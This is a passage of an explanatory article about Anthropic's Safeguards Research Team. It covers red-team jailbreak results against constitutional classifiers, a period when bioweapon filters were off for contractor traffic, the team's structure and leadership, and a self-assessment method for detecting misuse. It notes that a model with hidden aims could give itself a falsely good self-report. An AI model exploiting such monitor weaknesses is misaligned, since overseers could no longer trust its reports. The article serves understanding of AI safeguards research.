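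The evidence on robustness is less clear-cut than the evidence on cost. Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design and found no universal jailbreak. They did find one high-risk vulnerability, but a single case leaves the rate very uncertain. A standard 95% interval runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand queries, which includes the first design's rate of 0.019. Expert red teamers working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks against the two-stage system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

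The same tests cast doubt on how well the 2025 result applied to a practical product. The researchers had retrained the original two-classifier design and set it to refuse few harmless requests. Four attacks then got answers to all eight questions at the half-detail standard. The participants estimated that these attacks took an average of 27 hours' work.

### Traffic that bypassed the classifiers

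In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic disclosed a different kind of failure. Its biological-weapons classifiers had not run on any traffic from its human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. In *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Constantin (2026) reported for The Next Web that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges.

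The cause was a software flag meant for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so no reviewer saw the exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Anthropic acknowledged that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of the vendors.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate red teaming, and 62 from neither. Widespread misuse is therefore unlikely, though the search depended on one model's ability to recognise it.

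Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that Anthropic also retroactively raised its February risk rating from "very low" to "low" in the report's section on biological and chemical weapons. By his account, Anthropic's main worry was that other gaps like this one might exist. Mowshowitz thought that someone who claimed to have beaten the classifiers might well have found a way around them instead of a jailbreak. The bounty had already produced a small example when 128 tokens slipped through after a flag, and a better-trained classifier could not have prevented either failure.

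## What announcements, job adverts and press reports show about the team's launch and place

Anthropic introduced the team to the public in February 2025, but the team's name was already on the January paper. The exact day of the announcement is uncertain because Anthropic's index of its Alignment Science Blog gives only the month. The order of the entries doesn't reveal the day either. The index lists the newest months first, but if it also listed the newest entries first within each month, the announcement would predate the release of Constitutional Classifiers, which the announcement mentions in its opening sentence.

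### Mission and first members

Anthropic gave the team three main topics: jailbreak robustness, automated red teaming and monitoring. The monitoring was to cover both misuse and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Some tools could serve both purposes. The detective-novel publisher, for instance, could use one monitor to detect readers extracting endings and the chatbot starting to slip endings into ordinary recommendations. Sharma and colleagues had already suggested in the January paper that a developer could rewrite a classifier's constitution to cover misalignment.

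An unofficial summary of Anthropic's announcement divides the planned work into four areas:

- **Defences.** The team would develop classifiers, including some that use a model's internal workings.
- **Weaknesses.** It would study jailbreaks, including ones that use images, and automate red teaming.
- **Monitoring.** It would use AI tools such as Clio, which finds patterns across large numbers of conversations, to discover kinds of misuse that nobody had foreseen.
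- **Response and documentation.** It would work on rapid response to new jailbreaks, on AI control where the stakes are low, and on documents that set out the case for a system's safety.

This evidence is second-hand, but it fits earlier and later research. Many-shot jailbreaking, best-of-N jailbreaking and rapid response, all on the list, were subjects of the group's 2024 papers, so much of the plan continued existing research under a new name. The 2026 classifier system later included a probe that used a model's internal workings.

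The announcement named ten people. Sharma was the leader, and the other nine were Scott Goodfriend, Erik Jones, Taesung Lee, Euan Ong, Alwin Peng, Ted Sumers, Meg Tong, Jerry Wei and Giulio Zhou. Anthropic was also hiring "pragmatic research scientists and engineers" and planned to run some projects through MATS, as Perez and Sharma had done in 2024.

Anthropic was less clear about where the new team belonged. It described the team on its Alignment Science team's blog, but wrote that the new team would work "in close collaboration with Anthropic's broader Safeguards organization". The word "broader" implies that the team was part of Safeguards, while "collaboration with" could describe two separate groups. Anthropic also called the arrangement an "integration", and expected it to let the researchers help decide which threats to prepare for and learn quickly whether their methods worked in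 a real product.

### Three adverts, three descriptions

Anthropic's job adverts differ on where the Safeguards Research Team sits within the company. The first, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Safeguards*, was online by 30 March 2025. In it, the company placed the team within its "broader safeguards organization" and listed Alignment Science among the teams new staff would work with.

By 28 August, Anthropic was recruiting for a "Robustness Team" through a job advert titled *Research Engineer / Scientist, Robustness*. The description of the work was almost identical, but Anthropic now placed the team in both Alignment Science and the Safeguards organisation. It also removed Alignment Science from the list of collaborators, which makes sense if the team was now part of it.

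The third advert, Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, was online by 9 January 2026. In it, Anthropic listed "Safeguards Research" as one of seven topics, alongside scalable oversight, AI control and model welfare, but did not mention the Safeguards organisation.

| Online by | Name in the advert | Relation to Safeguards | Relation to Alignment Science |
|---|---|---|---|
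| 30 March 2025 | Safeguards Research Team | Part of it | Collaborator |
| 28 August 2025 | Robustness Team | Part of it | Part of it |
| 9 January 2026 | Safeguards Research (a topic) | Not mentioned | Part of it |

The simplest explanation is that Anthropic moved the team into Alignment Science during 2025, and perhaps renamed it, though none of the adverts mentions a move or a new name. The Robustness Team could instead have been a separate or smaller group whose recruiters reused the earlier text. It could also have reported to Alignment Science while working mainly for Safeguards, as the August wording literally suggests.

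Anthropic reused a lot of text in its job adverts. All three contain the same six sample projects, including an experiment on AI debate, where models argue opposing sides to help a person judge the answer. That is scalable oversight, one of Leike's subjects, and has little to do with jailbreaks. The March and August adverts also recommend the same five papers, a list that omits *Constitutional Classifiers*, the team's best-known work. Since Anthropic left that paper out for months, it could easily have left an outdated phrase about Safeguards in the August advert too.

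The dates show when each advert was online, not when Anthropic wrote it. The third advert refers to the safety report for Claude 4, so its text dates from May 2025 at the earliest. Anthropic may have written it before the August advert.

Reporters were still using the team's original name in February 2026, when they called Sharma the head of the Safeguards Research Team. If Anthropic had renamed the whole team by August 2025, the press was using an outdated title six months later. A change in reporting line fits the evidence somewhat better. It would also be consistent with October 2024, when Anthropic placed the sub-teams developing ASL-3 safety measures inside Alignment Science.

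### Researchers and the people who run the safeguards

The Safeguards organisation does a much wider range of work than the research team. In the February announcement, Anthropic said the organisation was responsible for deployment infrastructure, safety mechanisms and user policies. Its staff also test new models before release. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*, these tests include checks for bias and for how well Claude follows the usage policy on subjects such as self-harm and child exploitation.

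Anthropic's *Software Engineer, Safeguards*, an advert online by 9 January 2026, describes the daily work in more detail. Engineers build systems that detect abuse, sometimes with automatic enforcement, and send suspicious cases to analysts for review. They also examine users' complaints. Anthropic wanted at least five years' experience in software, preferably working on spam, fraud or abuse, whereas it had asked applicants to the research team for some experience of AI experiments. The advert is headed "Safeguards (Trust & Safety)", so the organisation probably grew out of the Trust & Safety group of 2024.

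If an account sent hundreds of similar requests for fraudulent emails, Safeguards engineers would have built the system that detects the pattern, and an analyst might review and close the account. A researcher would be more interested in whether a new method could detect the same scheme spread across fifty accounts, and would probably write a paper about the result. The two jobs depend on each other. According to the advert, engineers are expected to pass patterns of abuse to research teams, which can then use them to train more resistant models.

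The division is less clear for classifiers. In 2025 the new head of Safeguards, who had recently joined from Google DeepMind, posted a recruitment notice, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*. According to the post, Safeguards itself "builds constitutional classifiers and probes" and runs them on every exchange with Claude Opus. It was hiring research scientists as well as engineers for what the post called "a hard modeling task". The models would need to combine the prompt and the answer with information about the user's account, because a request for help with a cyberattack can look the same as legitimate security work.

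Both the research team and the wider Safeguards organisation built classifiers and worked on the live product. Sharma later counted "actually putting those defences into production" among his achievements. The two groups differed mainly in emphasis. The research team developed and published general methods, while the wider organisation had to keep particular systems running and enforce the rules.

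#### Does work on misuse help with misalignment?

Readers of the recruitment post questioned whether people worried about catastrophe should take these jobs. One argued that misuse through a company's own service was a smaller danger than misalignment and closer to being solved. Criminals could also use stolen models, the reader wrote, or models with downloadable weights, which the reader put at 6 to 12 months behind the best. The reader added that most misuse would involve other companies' models, which Anthropic's filters do not protect.

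The head of Safeguards answered that good defences at one company put pressure on others to match them, and gave the personal example of Anthropic's actions influencing the work at Google DeepMind. Another commenter thought the best argument for the work was that its methods might transfer to misalignment, but would still by default send people mainly concerned about misalignment to Alignment Science.

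How well a defence against misuse transfers to deceptive models probably depends on the method. A detailed list of permitted and forbidden chemistry is of little use there. A technique that reads a model's activations using little compute is more promising, since researchers could in principle train it to recognise deception instead of chemistry. It would be harder to test, though, because a model that hides its aims well leaves few examples to learn from, whereas people attack misuse defences constantly and each success provides one. The research team's brief covered both problems, so it had more reason than most of the Safeguards organisation to work on methods that apply to both.

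### Sharma's departure in February 2026

Sharma left Anthropic on 9 February 2026, about a year after the team's launch. *A 'World in Peril'* (Hawley, 2026) includes the full text of his letter to colleagues. "I've achieved what I wanted to here," he wrote, listing achievements including research on sycophancy, defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, and "one of the first AI safety cases" (a safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use). He was especially proud of recent work on "internal transparency mechanisms", meant to help the company live up to its values.

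Sharma's last project concerned how AI assistants might "make us less human". The week before, he and his co-authors had published a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Hawley reported that they found cases in which Claude endorsed users' beliefs that they were being persecuted, or wrote personal messages that users seemed to send word for word. In such conversations the user is at risk, even if nobody intends any harm. This work was different from research on jailbreaks, but close to the sycophancy research that Sharma first did at Anthropic.

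He gave his reasons for leaving in general terms. He said the world was "in peril" from a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one, and that he wanted to write, perhaps study poetry, and act with full integrity. In the passage that attracted most attention, he said he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", in himself, in wider society and at Anthropic, where "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

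Press accounts drew more specific conclusions. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* presented the letter as suggesting that Anthropic had drifted from its founding principles, and linked it to the company's fundraising and its work with the US Department of Defense. NDTV reported that commentators thought a compromise on safety might have prompted the resignation. South First's commentary *A coincidence that felt consequential* (2026), published three days after the departure, took the opposite view and called the letter a lament, not an accusation.

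Sharma criticised the company, so "lament" is a little too mild. But he named no decision, product or person, and he did not claim that Anthropic had weakened its safeguards. He also did not describe a decline, since he wrote that he had seen these pressures throughout his time there. The letter is therefore poor evidence for The Decoder's reading, and it contains nothing about a dispute over the research team.

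### New research under the Safeguards name

By 18 April 2026 Anthropic was hiring for another research group, Safeguards Labs. In the job advert *Research Engineer, Safeguards Labs*, it described the group as "a new team" that would serve as a "research arm" for Safeguards. Members would test ideas on stored data, then on a small part of live traffic, and hand the methods that worked to the Safeguards teams that run production systems. Anthropic wanted about three researchers for every software engineer. The group's research subjects included finding malicious accounts and organisations, and training Claude to refuse dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones.

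If the original team had moved to Alignment Science, Safeguards might have wanted researchers of its own again. But the advert does not mention the earlier team, and the new group could just as well have been an addition to it.

By October, Safeguards also had its own blog, separate from the Alignment Science Blog, where Anthropic had introduced the research team. On 16 October 2026, Erik Jones, one of the team's first ten members, and eight co-authors published a post on the Safeguards blog about a new way of detecting misuse. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) explained that criminal groups and activist hackers had begun running AI-driven attacks of a kind once associated with states. Anthropic therefore needed monitoring that improved as quickly as its models.

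Their method has Claude judge its own conversations. After each answer, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to reflect on whether the conversation is safe. Claude then records:

- whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, and what kind of harm;
- how urgently a person should review it;
- whether it refused;
- a one-sentence explanation.

Self-assessment takes little computing because the system has already stored the calculations Claude made while reading the conversation, so it needs to process only the new instruction and a few words of output. The probe in the 2026 classifiers saves computing in a similar way, but it helps decide whether to block an answer. Self-assessment begins after Claude has answered and belongs to the slower layer of monitoring that Anthropic had planned in October 2024.

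Zhang and colleagues compared self-assessment with a stronger model instructed to act as a classifier. On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations the classifier flagged as potentially harmful and 94% of those it marked as high priority, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

Even that rate could produce many false alarms. Suppose 1,000 conversations in a million are harmful. Self-assessment would catch about 780 of them but also flag about 9,990 harmless ones, so only around 7% of its alarms would be real. The priority score therefore matters, because analysts can use it to decide where to start.

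The 78% also measures agreement between two AI systems, and both could miss the same conversation. But the researchers reported that since June self-assessment had uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified, so it was doing more than copying an existing classifier. Another difficulty is that Claude is judging a conversation it has just taken part in. A jailbreak that misleads Claude into helping might also mislead it about what it has done, and a model with hidden aims would have a reason to give itself a good report. The method looks better suited to detecting misuse than misalignment, the two halves of the team's original mission.

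It is unclear who leads the research now. Hawley did not name a successor to Sharma, and the advert for Safeguards Labs does not identify that team's leader. The article's byline lists names without teams. Jones is the only one of the ten founding members on it, but being the last author does not make him Sharma's successor.
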